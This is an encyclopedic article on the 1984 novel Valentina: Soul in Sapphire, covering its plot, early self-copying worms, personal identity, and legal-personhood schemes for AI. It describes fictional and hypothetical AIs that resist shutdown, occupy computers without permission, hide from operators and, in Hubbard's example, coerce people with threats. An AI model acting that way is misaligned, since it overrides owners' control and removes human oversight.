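# Valentina: Soul in Sapphire, the 1984 novel of a self-aware program that seeks legal rights

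## The book, its authors and its story

*Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* is a science fiction novel by Joseph H. Delaney, an American lawyer, and Marc Stiegler, an American software developer. Baen Books published it in October 1984. Its heroine, Valentina, is a computer program that has become self-aware and runs on a network of other people's machines. The book comes up in discussions of rights for artificial intelligence mainly because Valentina makes herself into a corporation to gain legal protection. D J Rout, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2021, calls it the source of the idea that a sapient AI would do this, but offers no evidence that the idea was new.

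### A lawyer and a programmer

Delaney (1932–1999) was fifty when his first story, "Brainchild", appeared in the American science fiction magazine *Analog* in June 1982. John Clute, who wrote the SF Encyclopedia's *Delaney, Joseph H* entry, files the story under the theme "Apes as Human", so Delaney was apparently interested in what counts as human before he wrote about a computer program denied that status.

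Stiegler, born in 1954, had been selling stories to *Analog* since 1980. They are hard science fiction, which tries to keep its science and engineering plausible. In the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Stiegler, Clute describes him as a writer who sets up a neat problem and solves it with technology, and finds "a similar bent" in *Valentina*.

Some of Stiegler's later work helps explain the novel. His best-known story, "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), follows a woman through the singularity, a point at which technology feeds its own growth and changes human life beyond recognition. She survives it because she never loses her sense of who she is. A character in *Valentina* already worries about how a mind stays itself while its contents change. Also in 1989, before the World Wide Web existed, Stiegler argued in an article, "Hypermedia and the Singularity", that hypertext (linked documents) would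 speed up the growth of knowledge. Soon afterwards he became a manager at Project Xanadu, Ted Nelson's long attempt to build a hypertext system.

From the late 1990s Stiegler worked on computer security, particularly an approach called capability security. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program that a user starts can do nearly everything the user can do, including reading private files and sending them elsewhere. Under capability security, a program can use only the particular files and devices it has been given. Stiegler built a desktop that works this way, CapDesk, and at HP Labs he helped develop Polaris, which puts similar limits on Windows programs. Such limits would have made it hard for Valentina to settle on computers without their owners' permission, as the novel's plot requires.

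The book contains plenty of law and hacking. Delaney probably handled most of the law and Stiegler most of the hacking, but they share credit for the whole book.

### From magazine to paperback

Valentina first appeared in a novella of the same name in the May 1984 issue of *Analog*, which Stanley Schmidt edited. "Valentina" won the magazine's readers' poll and was a finalist for the 1985 Hugo Award. Two more stories followed, *The Crystal Ball* and *The Light in the Looking Glass*, which Author Wars' bibliographic records place in the August and September issues.

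The October paperback is a fix-up, the science fiction term for a novel assembled from stories first published separately. It ran to 318 pages and cost $3.50. According to the copyright page, reproduced in Author Wars' *Valentina* record, "portions" of the novel had appeared in *Analog*, so the rest was presumably new to readers.

The last story and the book carry cover dates only one month apart, which is close for a fix-up, and Don D'Ammassa reviewed the novel in the September issue of *Science Fiction Chronicle*, before its official month of publication. Delaney and Stiegler must have finished the book before they could know how readers took the third story. *Valentina* looks more like a novel that *Analog* published partly in advance than a book assembled from old magazine stories. Baen also promoted it with an excerpt at the back of another of its paperbacks, *The Return of Retief*.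 The three stories presumably follow Valentina's career in order, but the published synopses treat the book as one continuous tale and don't show where each story begins or ends.

### Persons, property and mainframes

Most of the trouble in the plot starts because the heroine "does not and cannot own the machine on which she runs," as a reader with the pen name ppint wrote in a 2016 review on 45worlds. The law prevents her from owning it, and a few legal terms explain why.

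A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and sue. A human being is a natural person. A corporation is a corporate person, created when somebody files the documents the law requires. It can own a building, lease out the top floor and sue in its own name if the tenant stops paying. A car is not a legal person, so any claim over damage to it belongs to its owner.

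The boundaries of legal personhood are looser than the definition suggests. An op-ed from the Future of Life Institute gives only one minimum requirement, the right to sue, and adds that lawyers still have not settled which other rights a corporation should have. Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* says that legal persons get some, but not all, of the rights of human beings. For instance, a corporation cannot vote or marry.

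Calling something a person in this sense does not imply that it has an inner life. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) observes that legal systems have long extended personhood to non-human entities, most prominently corporations, for either instrumental or inherent reasons. An instrumental reason is that the arrangement is useful: business runs more smoothly if a company can hold property and answer lawsuits under its own name. An inherent reason would be something about the entity itself that deserves recognition. Valentina's case involves both. Clute describes her as trying to prove her selfhood, which is an inherent claim, but she takes up a legal form that lawmakers designed for the convenience of business.

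Without that form, Valentina has the same legal status as the car, because the law of 1984 treated a program as a thing. Whoever ran the computer could delete it, and the deletion could wrong only the program's owner.

The computers in the novel are mostly mainframes, large central machines that many people share, each working from a separate terminal. In 1984 a university or a bank would own one and divide its storage among the users, often for a fee. Clute writes that Valentina struggles "to gain memory space in networked mainframes across the world". That means using storage that other people pay for, and an operator who notices an unexplained program taking up space has good reason to remove it.

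### Valentina's story

The novel opens in 1993, nine years after its publication, in a world with many space stations. Celeste Hackett, a gifted programmer, accidentally brings Valentina to life. The program becomes self-aware on Valentine's Day and takes her name from the day. According to the back-cover text, she is the only self-aware being on the whole network, and Celeste is her only friend.

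Descriptions of Celeste vary. On the back cover she is a "programmer extraordinaire"; in Fantastic Fiction's *Valentina* synopsis she is a shy college student and computer genius. The reviewer ppint is less kind, describing Valentina's two human helpers as brilliant at their work but stereotypes at the outset, one a dirty, smelly slob of a man and the other a dowdy, overweight woman. The woman is almost certainly Celeste, though ppint names nobody. ppint also describes Valentina as a youngster in need of help who contacts the two programmers, which sounds odd if one of them made her. The most likely explanation is that Celeste wrote the program without knowing it would become self-aware, and found out when it contacted her.

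After introducing Valentina and her creator, the novel leaves them for fifty or more pages, by the count of a Goodreads reviewer who writes as Printable Tire. The reviewer also complained that the book as a whole spends more time with the pair's enemies than with them.

Those enemies are an unscrupulous lawyer and two computer wizards hired to destroy Valentina. The synopsis omits their names, whether the lawyer hired the wizards, and what anyone would gain from destroying her. They do not seem to be cartoon villains, since ppint calls them "rarely purely evil" and no fools. A lawyer is a well-chosen enemy for Valentina because a lawyer would know that erasing her is legally, at worst, damage to somebody's property.

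According to the back cover, someone enslaves Valentina in the middle of the story, and she escapes. Enemies then attack her, she defends herself, and they almost purge her, a programmer's term for clearing unwanted files off a machine. The cover text does not identify her enslaver or explain what slavery means for a program, but presumably someone gains control of the machine she runs on and puts her to work. Much of the fighting takes place in code, in hacking scenes that Printable Tire found dense and very numerous.

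According to ppint, each attempt to help Valentina leaves her and the two programmers in worse trouble and presents them with new temptations. Finding their separate ways through makes all three grow up, sometimes in surprising directions.

Printable Tire quotes a passage in which a sound wakes another human character, Steve Schiwetz. The narration describes his waking as a hardware routine in which neurons demand that he match the input from his ears to a memory, and then his motor systems take over. Printable Tire does not mention which side Schiwetz is on.

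In the legal plot, which runs alongside the hacking, Valentina incorporates so that there will be a person for the law to protect. Rout took from the book that "legal protection isn't perfect protection", so she evidently remains in some danger after incorporating, though Rout does not specify whether the near-purge comes before or after. Several Goodreads readers remark on how much law the novel contains, and one found the explanations of it tedious at times. None of them describes a trial, so it is uncertain whether Valentina argues for her selfhood in front of a judge or wins what she wins through filings alone.

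### The ending

The book ends with what Printable Tire calls cyber-sex, which leads to "behavior modification in the real world". Printable Tire found this "more creepy than enlightening as it was meant to be", but doesn't say who the partners are or which behaviour changes.

An earlier passage in the review suggests how the scene might be enlightening. Valentina has been studying a human mind, and it horrifies her. Her own memory only grows, whereas human memory keeps being overwritten, and at first she concludes that people can have no lasting identity. She later decides that a mind can keep its identity even as that identity changes, so long as recent memories and useful old ones carry over. If the authors mean this seriously, every experience changes the person who has it, and an intimate one changes them more than most. On that view, the last scene shows two minds meeting so closely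 that one of them is changed, which is no more sinister than the way love or friendship changes people.

Printable Tire does not spell out the objection, but it is easy to infer. "Behavior modification" normally means deliberately changing someone else, and agreeing to sex does not mean agreeing to that. Friends and lovers do change each other without asking permission, but they do it slowly and in ways the other person can notice and resist. A partner who could read how a mind stores its memories might be able to choose the change in advance.

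Much therefore depends on whether anyone in the scene intends the result, since "leads to" could describe either a plan or a side effect. It also matters whether Valentina is one of the partners, as her place in the story suggests. If she is, and she intends the change, she ends the novel by tampering with someone else's mind after spending it fighting off people who want to tamper with hers.

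## A mind that is a program on other people's computers

The novel treats Valentina as a running program, separate from any machine she runs on, so she can leave one computer and carry on in another. In a 45worlds review, ppint suggests that this may be the first AI novel whose authors realised that the intelligence emerges from "the nested software suites in operation" rather than from the hardware.

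Valentina is a program that can move between computers, whereas most famous computers in fiction are specific machines that someone could point to. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the computer of one spaceship, and an astronaut disables him by removing his components. Colossus, in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), is a huge American military computer. A robot is even easier to point to, because it has a body. Smashing a computer that Valentina had already left would not harm her, but deleting her program could kill her even if the computer running it was undamaged.

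Robots are more like Valentina than they look, because their minds are also software. In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, an article published in the magazine *Student Lawyer* three months after the novel came out, the California lawyer Robert Freitas (1985) imagined a family moving house. They leave their household robot behind but take its software and load it into the robot at the new address, erasing whatever mind was there before. Freitas concluded that if robots had rights, the rights should logically belong to the software.

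### Living in borrowed memory

A program needs memory to hold it and processor time to run. On a shared mainframe, the operating system rations both among the users, and the operator can withdraw either. If a program loses its processor time, it stops, then continues from the next instruction when it gets time again, as if it had never stopped. If it loses its memory, it is gone unless a copy exists somewhere else.

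Computer operators can stop, erase or copy Valentina during routine work, without wishing her any harm. An operator who shuts the machine down for maintenance stops her. One who deletes unidentified files to make room forces her to move to another machine, or erases her if she has nowhere to go. Operators also copy disks onto magnetic tape as a precaution against breakdowns, so a bank might unknowingly keep a complete copy of Valentina on a shelf for years, and she would have no say in whether anyone ever loaded it.

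### The networks of 1984

To move between computers she also needs a network, and in 1984 the United States had several that did not work together well. That April, John Quarterman (1984), of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a guide to them for new users that began with his separate addresses on three of these networks. Some existed mainly to carry electronic mail. According to *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v1.3*, CSNET served university scientists who had no access to the ARPANET, the US government's research network, and BITNET offered mail and mailing lists. A mail network delivers text but doesn't normally let a visiting program run on the computer at the other end.

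The Internet allowed more than that, but it was tiny. *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994) lists 562 connected computers for August 1983 and 1,961 for October 1985. The novel opens in 1993, and by October of that year the count was 2,056,000, so the back cover's "vast unliving network" was a good forecast.

Programs that moved themselves between computers already existed. John Shoch and Jon Hupp's *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where a local network joined more than 100 Altos, an early kind of personal computer. Many of the Altos sat idle at night, running a memory test. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, could use them. Each worm consisted of several segments, one to a machine. To grow, a segment sent a message to check whether another machine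 was idle. If it was, the segment had that machine restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments then sent each other regular status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others assumed it had failed and replaced it. The simplest worm did nothing except keep itself running in this way. One worm ran for over a month.

These worms intruded much less on their host computers than Valentina does. An Alto had to accept a worm's request to restart, because the design gave outsiders no way to seize control of a running program. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for using a disk, so that a worm could not damage anybody's files. Any user could get a machine back by restarting it. Valentina needs lasting storage on computers whose owners have not given permission.

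In the early 1970s, Bob Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built a program called Creeper, which came closer to Valentina's range. It moved across the ARPANET, taking its files and current state with it. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Valentina's enemies do much the same to her, but unlike Creeper, she is self-aware and can be harmed.

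One Xerox experiment also helps explain why an operator would want Valentina gone. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed. When anyone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. Some of the Altos were behind locked doors, so nobody could switch them all off by hand, but Shoch and Hupp had prepared a message that ordered every segment of the worm to stop. The message worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building. An operator who had dealt with this would probably delete an unknown program before considering whether it was a person. The episode also suggests that Valentina could be harmed even if nobody attacked her, since a mind that travels by copying itself can suffer copying errors.

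In November 1988 a worm by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, spread across the Internet and entered computers without their owners' permission, so the novel was right that uninvited programs would be able to do this by 1993. It was less accurate in having them run on mainframes, because the Internet grew largely through smaller computers. The real 1993 also had neither a self-aware program nor the novel's many space stations, though D J Rout argues in a Goodreads review that this doesn't weaken the book's treatment of law and artificial persons.

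### Earlier novels about minds in software

ppint's cautious suggestion that *Valentina* came first runs into trouble with the fiction of the 1970s.

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is about a self-aware computer who fights to stop people from turning him off. Novotny (2019), in *When Harlie Was One*, places the story in the laboratories of a company, Human Analogue Computers. HARLIE therefore has the same legal problem as Valentina, but he is in one known location. The novel also ties his mind to special hardware. Donald Byrd (1981), in *Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers*, a survey for the computer magazine *Byte*, mocked it for explaining intelligence with "judgment circuits", when software can do anything that hardware can. Gerrold's book also contains one of the first fictional computer viruses, but the virus is not HARLIE.

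In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), the hero, a fugitive programmer, releases "tapeworms" into a national computer network, and nobody can remove the toughest of them without dismantling the network. Shoch and Hupp quote the novel at the start of their article. None of the worms is a person, though, and Byrd classes the book with stories about "dumb" computers.

In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student named Gregory Burgess writes a program to break into IBM mainframes over telephone links, take as much storage as their normal work can spare, and avoid detection. Two days after its release it controls 114 systems. Burgess tries to destroy it and fails. About three years later it contacts him in fluent English, self-aware and spread over 20,195 systems. Like Valentina, who appeared seven years after Ryan's novel, P-1 is software that lives on other people's computers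 and has to hide from them. At least some computer scientists knew the idea too, since Shoch and Hupp recommended Ryan's novel to their readers in 1982.

*Valentina* improves on *P-1* in ways Byrd had asked for. He found P-1 wildly improbable and suggested that Ryan could have made the book more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, inventing more advanced IBM computers and making Burgess a genius. Delaney and Stiegler's novel opens in 1993 with a computer genius. Stiegler was a software developer and may well have read *Byte*, though the match could easily be a coincidence.

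Byrd's main complaint was that P-1 could learn nothing from the Shakespeare and daily newspapers it reads, because no program could come to understand English on its own. This part of his criticism has aged badly, since language models now learn English mainly by processing enormous amounts of text, though they use far more hardware than P-1's 5,805 megabytes.

### What keeps a mind the same

If Valentina is neither a body nor a machine, something else has to make her the same person from one week to the next. The novel explores this question by having her examine a human mind, in a passage that Printable Tire's Goodreads review quotes at length.

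Human forgetting horrifies Valentina because of how people store memories. Her own memories sit in separate blocks, but the human mind breaks a new idea into pieces, and each piece alters a different part of one common store. To recall the idea, the mind reads a large part of the store at once and reassembles the pieces, which works as long as at least one copy of each has not been overwritten. She stops fearing that forgetting leaves a different mind behind once she notices that the losses are gradual and that useful memories survive.

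The British philosopher Derek Parfit worked on the same problem in *Reasons and Persons*, also published in 1984. A University of Kentucky handout sets out the two relations his account uses. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, as when a woman remembers something she did last year or carries out a plan she made then. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A man of eighty may remember nothing from when he was ten, but if he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten, the chain is unbroken.

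A person can remain continuous from year to year and still lose most of their memories. If 90% of a person's memories survive each year, fewer than half are left after seven years and about 12% after twenty. Continuity holds throughout, because each year the person keeps 90% of the memories they had the year before. Valentina's point about useful memories softens this result a little. If a tenth of the memories are used so constantly that they never fade, and the rest shrink as before, about 21% survive the twenty years.

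Valentina is content with continuity. Parfit wasn't, quite. As an MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) handout notes, he thought connectedness mattered more for survival. On that ranking, the person in the example has much less of what matters in common with herself in twenty years than with herself next week, and Valentina's first reaction had something to it. (Parfit himself found his view liberating, so he would not have shared the horror.)

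By either measure Valentina does better than a human being, because she forgets nothing, but this also increases her need for storage. If she adds the same amount of memory every year, after twenty years her memories take up twenty times the space they did after one, all of it on other people's computers. The SF Encyclopedia describes the search for memory space as half of her struggle, and if she never overwrote anything, she would never finish searching. If the space ran out, she would have to start forgetting, and would need to apply to herself the argument she had worked out for humans.

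Parfit's account also suits a mind that changes machines. Steuwer (2020) writes in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that what matters for Parfit is connectedness and continuity "with any cause". A transfer down a telephone line would therefore preserve what matters as well as the survival of a brain would. Philosophers who tie identity to a particular body or brain would find it hard to say what Valentina's survival consists of.

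### Copies, guilt and the right to run

A program can also become two programs, and Shoch and Hupp describe how this can happen by accident. Take a worm with one segment at each end of a cable. If somebody disconnects the repeater in the middle, each segment stops receiving reports from the other, treats it as dead and recruits a new partner. Reconnect the repeater and there are two complete worms. If Valentina kept a full copy of herself on each side of such a break, she could go into a network failure as one person and come out as two. (If the two sides held different memories, the result would be a pair of damaged minds instead.)

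Both Valentinas would remember her whole life, but they can't both be her, since they are not each other. Philosophers discuss a human version in which a surgeon transplants the two halves of one brain into two bodies. The course notes *What Matters in Survival* give Parfit's answer that there may be no fact about which person is the original, and that we should value the continuity, which both of them have. This is reassuring about whether Valentina survives, but a court would still need to know which Valentina owes a debt or goes to prison.

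Freitas asked about this kind of case. In his example, a robot commits a felony while running an aggressive "Personality A", but is running a mild "Personality M" when the police catch it. Have they arrested the wrong person? Are all the other copies of A guilty too, and if not, would trying a second copy for the same crime be double jeopardy? He leaves the questions open. A sensible answer would probably depend on when the copy was made. Suppose a program robs a bank on Tuesday. A copy made on Wednesday remembers the robbery and is as closely connected to the robber as the original is. A copy made the previous month, before the program thought of robbing banks, shares its character but has done nothing, so punishing it would be like punishing someone for what an identical twin did.

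Backups similarly complicate the law of murder. Freitas wonders whether shooting a robot is attempted murder, battery or "larceny of time" if a repair shop then reloads its mind from storage. The shooting is plainly a killing if there is no backup, because the victim loses everything, but with a backup from the night before, the victim loses only a day of memories, as people can after a concussion.

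Freitas's best question is whether a program's right to life means a right to run or only a right to remain in storage. He compares storage without running to keeping a human being in a permanent coma, which he thinks would be unconstitutional. The comparison is good if nobody ever restarts the program, but weaker for a pause, because a patient in a coma ages and a stored program doesn't, although its friends age and the world changes in the meantime.

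A right to run is also far more expensive to respect than a right to storage. Storing a program on tape costs almost nothing, but running it takes processor time, and Valentina runs on strangers' computers. Freitas jokes that robot lobbyists may one day press Congress for more public memory banks. Without public provision, a right to run would be of little use to a program that couldn't pay for a computer, and in 1984 a program could not own money or sign a lease in its own name.

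## Incorporation as a route to legal protection

A corporation can own money and sign leases, so Valentina sets one up. *All Volitional Beings Deserve Rights* (2013), a short post on the blog Necessary Facts, gives the fullest published account of this part of the novel. By incorporating, Valentina gains the rights of an artificial person that never dies. She then "extends those rights to empower her own emancipation". The post also mentions a courtroom conflict, so at least part of the legal dispute apparently goes before a judge.

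None of the published accounts explains which papers Valentina files, who signs them or what the corporation owns. Under American law, an incorporator forms a corporation by signing a short document, the articles of incorporation, and sending it to a state official with a fee. The incorporator has to be a legal person, so Valentina would have needed either a forged signature or a human one, most plausibly Celeste's. Incorporating would be easier for her today. According to the blog post, electronic filing was science fiction in 1984 and is now routine, and a government office cannot tell where a form came from if it is complete and the fee arrives.

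The corporation also needs assets. With money, it can rent space on a mainframe, but to protect Valentina it probably has to own her as well.

### Owner, manager or property

"Valentina incorporates herself" could describe three different arrangements.

Valentina cannot own the corporation by holding its shares, because shares are property and she cannot own property. Ownership would put her in the strongest position, since shareholders elect the directors and can sell or close the company.

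Valentina could control the corporation without owning it. Celeste would hold the shares, sit on the board and carry out Valentina's decisions. This works only as long as Celeste cooperates, because Valentina could not take her to court. Chesterman mentions a Roman parallel, the *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and trade with despite not being a legal person. The fund still belonged to the master, who could take it back.

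Or the corporation could own Valentina, as companies own other software. Whoever held the rights to the program would transfer them to the company. Anyone who deleted her would then be damaging the company's property, and the company could sue.

The plan works best if the corporation owns Valentina and she controls the corporation. She then decides what happens to the company's property, including herself, which is about as close as property can come to owning itself. But someone else still has to hold shares, and the corporation can't hold them all because American companies generally cannot vote their own stock. Whoever holds the shares can replace the directors or sell the company, including Valentina. Even if her friend Celeste held them, they could pass to heirs who might not be Valentina's friends.

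### Testing the argument

The reasoning behind the plan goes roughly like this:

1. The law protects legal persons and their property.
2. Filing the right documents creates a legal person.
3. A program can direct that person.
4. So harm to the program becomes a wrong that the law can remedy.

The conclusion also requires that the corporation own the program. If it doesn't, deleting Valentina doesn't wrong the corporation, because it loses nothing it owns.

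Premise 1 is true, but the law protects property less than it protects people. Someone who destroys property normally has to pay what it was worth. If an enemy erased Valentina and a court valued her at $200,000, the company would receive the money, but no one would be left to decide how to use it. A court can also order people to leave property alone. This would help her more, but she would have to learn of the attack and persuade a judge before it happened, and deleting a program takes only seconds.

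The owners of the computers Valentina runs on have property rights too. A corporation has no right to keep its software on a bank's mainframe without permission, so the bank could demand its removal and sue the corporation for the storage Valentina had already used. Incorporation therefore does little for her on other people's machines, and may even make things worse, unless the corporation pays rent.

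Premise 2 is the safest, but the legal person that the documents create is the corporation, and Valentina herself remains a thing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) similarly argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when a country grants a river legal personhood, the new person is really an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature can abolish that organisation, and the river will keep flowing. Likewise, if a state dissolved Valentina's company because nobody had filed its annual report, she would still be running, but without protection. The company would also continue to exist if somebody erased her.

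Whether premise 3 holds depends on the state and the type of company. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Valentina could find a human director who follows her advice, but directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders and are supposed to use their own judgement. A director who spent all the company's money on keeping one program alive could face legal trouble if a shareholder objected, though probably nobody would object if Celeste were the only shareholder.

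The biggest problem is debt. When a company can't pay, its creditors can have its assets seized and sold, and this company's most valuable asset is Valentina. A court could auction her, which it couldn't do to a human manager, and the buyer could copy, alter or delete her. Instead of hiring computer wizards, the unscrupulous lawyer among her enemies might only need to buy one of the company's unpaid bills.

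No published account says whether the lawyer in the novel tries this. The reported attacks on Valentina, in which she is enslaved and nearly purged, are cruder. Her enemies use code, and the law can usually respond only afterwards.

### Companies without people

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a real version of the plan without a human shareholder. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC. Like a corporation, an LLC protects its owners from the company's debts, but it lets them write most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. The owners are called members, and an LLC does not need a board of directors. In 1984 only Wyoming and Florida had laws allowing LLCs, so Delaney and Stiegler had good reason to use a corporation.

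In the simplest version, one person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The person then resigns, leaving the company with no members. However, many states dissolve an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member.

A more elaborate version avoids that rule. In *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, Yampolskiy (2018) describes a person forming two LLCs and putting a separate program in charge of each. The person then makes each company a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, the other company, but no human owns either. Valentina could run one of them. The other would not need an intelligent program. Yampolskiy notes that a few "if" statements would be enough, or a program that made decisions at random.

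This might not survive a lawsuit, and Yampolskiy himself writes "if that maneuver is upheld in courts". A judge might decide that when legislators required a company to have a member, they didn't mean a second empty company. Courts can also disregard a company's separate existence when people use it for fraud or injustice, and make those people pay. Nobody would be behind Bayern's pair of companies, which might make a judge more reluctant to accept the arrangement in the first place.

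Some legislatures have since made software-run companies easier to form. Reyes, an American law professor, reports that Wyoming passed a law in 2021 confirming that "algorithmically managed" businesses could be LLCs. Tennessee followed in 2022 with a law for organisations run by smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Most of these programs are passive, unlike Valentina. For companies that humans have almost no part in running or owning, Reyes suggests a "limited personhood" under which people could sue the company and it could buy insurance, but it would have no other rights. This might protect people from Valentina's company, but it would not help Valentina, who needs a company that can own things and sue.

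Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was alarmed by Bayern's method. In the 2018 article, and in a paper from the same year called "Human Indignity", he warned that it would degrade human beings, and that in countries that restrict speech and religion, a company run by software might have more freedom than the citizens. He also worried that, because companies don't die, a program could build up a fortune over a very long time without dividing it among heirs, and then spend it on politics. He overstates one detail, since American federal law bars corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates, though they can spend without limit on independent campaigning.

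Much of this is a complaint about corporations in general, since companies run by humans can also last for centuries and buy political influence. When software runs the company, there is the added problem that nobody in charge can go to prison or feel ashamed. Yampolskiy's strongest point is that the method works equally well for a random number generator, so successful incorporation is no evidence that a program has a mind.

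### Recognition for Valentina's own sake

The last step of Valentina's plan is her emancipation. If she controls the corporation that owns her, she can have it give up its rights in her, much as an owner can free a slave. But the law can then treat a freed slave as a natural person because he or she is a human being. A program that its owner has given up is abandoned property, which a finder can generally keep. To be free in any useful sense, Valentina needs a court or legislature to recognise her as a person because of what she is.

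*Do Androids Dream?* (2011), by the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard, proposed a test for such cases. It begins with a university computer system that announces it is now a person. The system has spread over the Internet to other large systems, so shutting it down would be useless. It offers the university 70% of its computing capacity in return for power and upkeep, and says it will stop any desktop computer connected to the Internet from working until they reach an agreement. Hubbard argues that, unless there is a very good reason to refuse, such a machine should have a legal right to own itself if it has three capacities. It must be able to interact with its surroundings and to think and communicate in complex ways. It must have a sense of being a self, with a plan for its life that it cares about achieving. And it must be able to live in a community with other persons, at least on the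 basis of mutual self-interest.

Valentina easily meets the requirement for thought and communication. She makes friends with Celeste, studies a human mind and fights off expert programmers. She also has a sense of self, since she worries about what makes a mind the same over time and tries to prove her selfhood. Her plan for her life is less clear. The published accounts mostly mention a wish for storage, safety and freedom, but many people have plans no more detailed than that.

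Living in a community is the difficult requirement for Valentina, because she takes other people's storage without asking. Hubbard's university computer is worse in that it threatens people, but it at least offers them something in return. Incorporation could help Valentina's case, because a company can rent storage, keep its contracts and answer a lawsuit if it breaks one. Ten years of paying the rent would be decent evidence that she can live with other people on fair terms, though the filing itself would prove nothing about her.

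Hubbard leaves open how a court would administer the test. This is a serious gap, because a program could claim to have a self and a life plan without having either. The test also covers only self-ownership. Hubbard treats voting and other political rights separately, so Valentina could pass the test without gaining the right to vote.

### The current dispute

Alexander and colleagues distinguish corporate persons, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom it merely recognises because they exist whether or not anyone has registered them. This contrast fits Valentina's problem well. In international law, this recognition is called legal identity, and for a human being it normally begins with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. It brings rights to life and due process, and freedom from slavery.

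Legal identity would give Valentina nearly everything her corporation cannot. Deleting her could count as killing, and no creditor could have her sold. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity to corporate-style personhood for at least some advanced future systems, though they think the law can manage today's systems as objects. Their main concern is legal consistency. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, which they cannot do if the law treats the robots as objects.

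Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant AI personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He argues that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, whereas giving a program its own legal personality would let its makers avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He objects less to company structures for AI systems, provided any limit on liability is transparent and follows the ordinary rules for companies. He might therefore accept Valentina's plan as a business arrangement, but it would not make her a person in her own right.

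The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects personhood for any artefact. In her 2026 blog post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she maintains that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. She adds that giving responsibility to anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would make it "just a vector of power for capital". Owners could produce as many artificial persons as they could afford.

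The argument about copying is strong against giving programs votes but weaker against protecting Valentina from deletion. A rule against killing her would not give her owners any extra power, although they could abuse a rule that forced other people to store every copy. The novel contradicts the claim that no artefact can be a human being's peer. Readers who accept Valentina as the book presents her will find it hard to agree with Bryson, but the book can't show that anyone could build her.

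### State bans

At least four American states had barred AI personhood by the autumn of 2026. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Idaho's law to July 2022, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) adds North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, its law excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The law's sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots running for office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

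Other states have tried to ban AI personhood. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, had told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (quoted in Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The bill apparently failed to become law, since by June Oklahoma had passed almost no AI rules and Maynard was hoping to revive some of his ideas (High Plains Public Radio, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

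The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires anyone to consider new scientific evidence. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June.

A ban of this kind would stop Valentina from being recognised as a person, but not necessarily from using a corporation. Tennessee can treat an organisation run by software as a legal person without treating the software as one. Oklahoma's bill expressly left existing corporations alone, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Ohio is considering a stricter bill, which *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* describes as denying AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners. Even under that bill, Celeste could probably own the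 company, manage it herself and take Valentina's advice.

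## How the novel was received and where it is cited

The novella did better than the novel. *Analog*'s readers chose "Valentina" as the best novella or novelette of 1984, ahead of "The Weigher" by Eric Vinicoff and Marcia Martin and stories by Charles Harness, Ben Bova and Timothy Zahn. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Analog Readers Poll 1985* shows that the May issue, which carried the novella, also had the winning fact article and cover. Neither of the two sequels is on the list.

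"Valentina" was a finalist for the 1985 Hugo Award for best novella but lost to John Varley's "Press Enter", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* had published in the same month that "Valentina" appeared. It was Delaney's third Hugo nomination for a novella in three years, and he won none of them, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Joseph H. Delaney* page. Varley's story also has a mind growing unnoticed in a computer network, but that mind kills people who find out about it and makes their deaths look like suicide. Valentina wants friends and legal protection, and the main danger in her story comes from humans.

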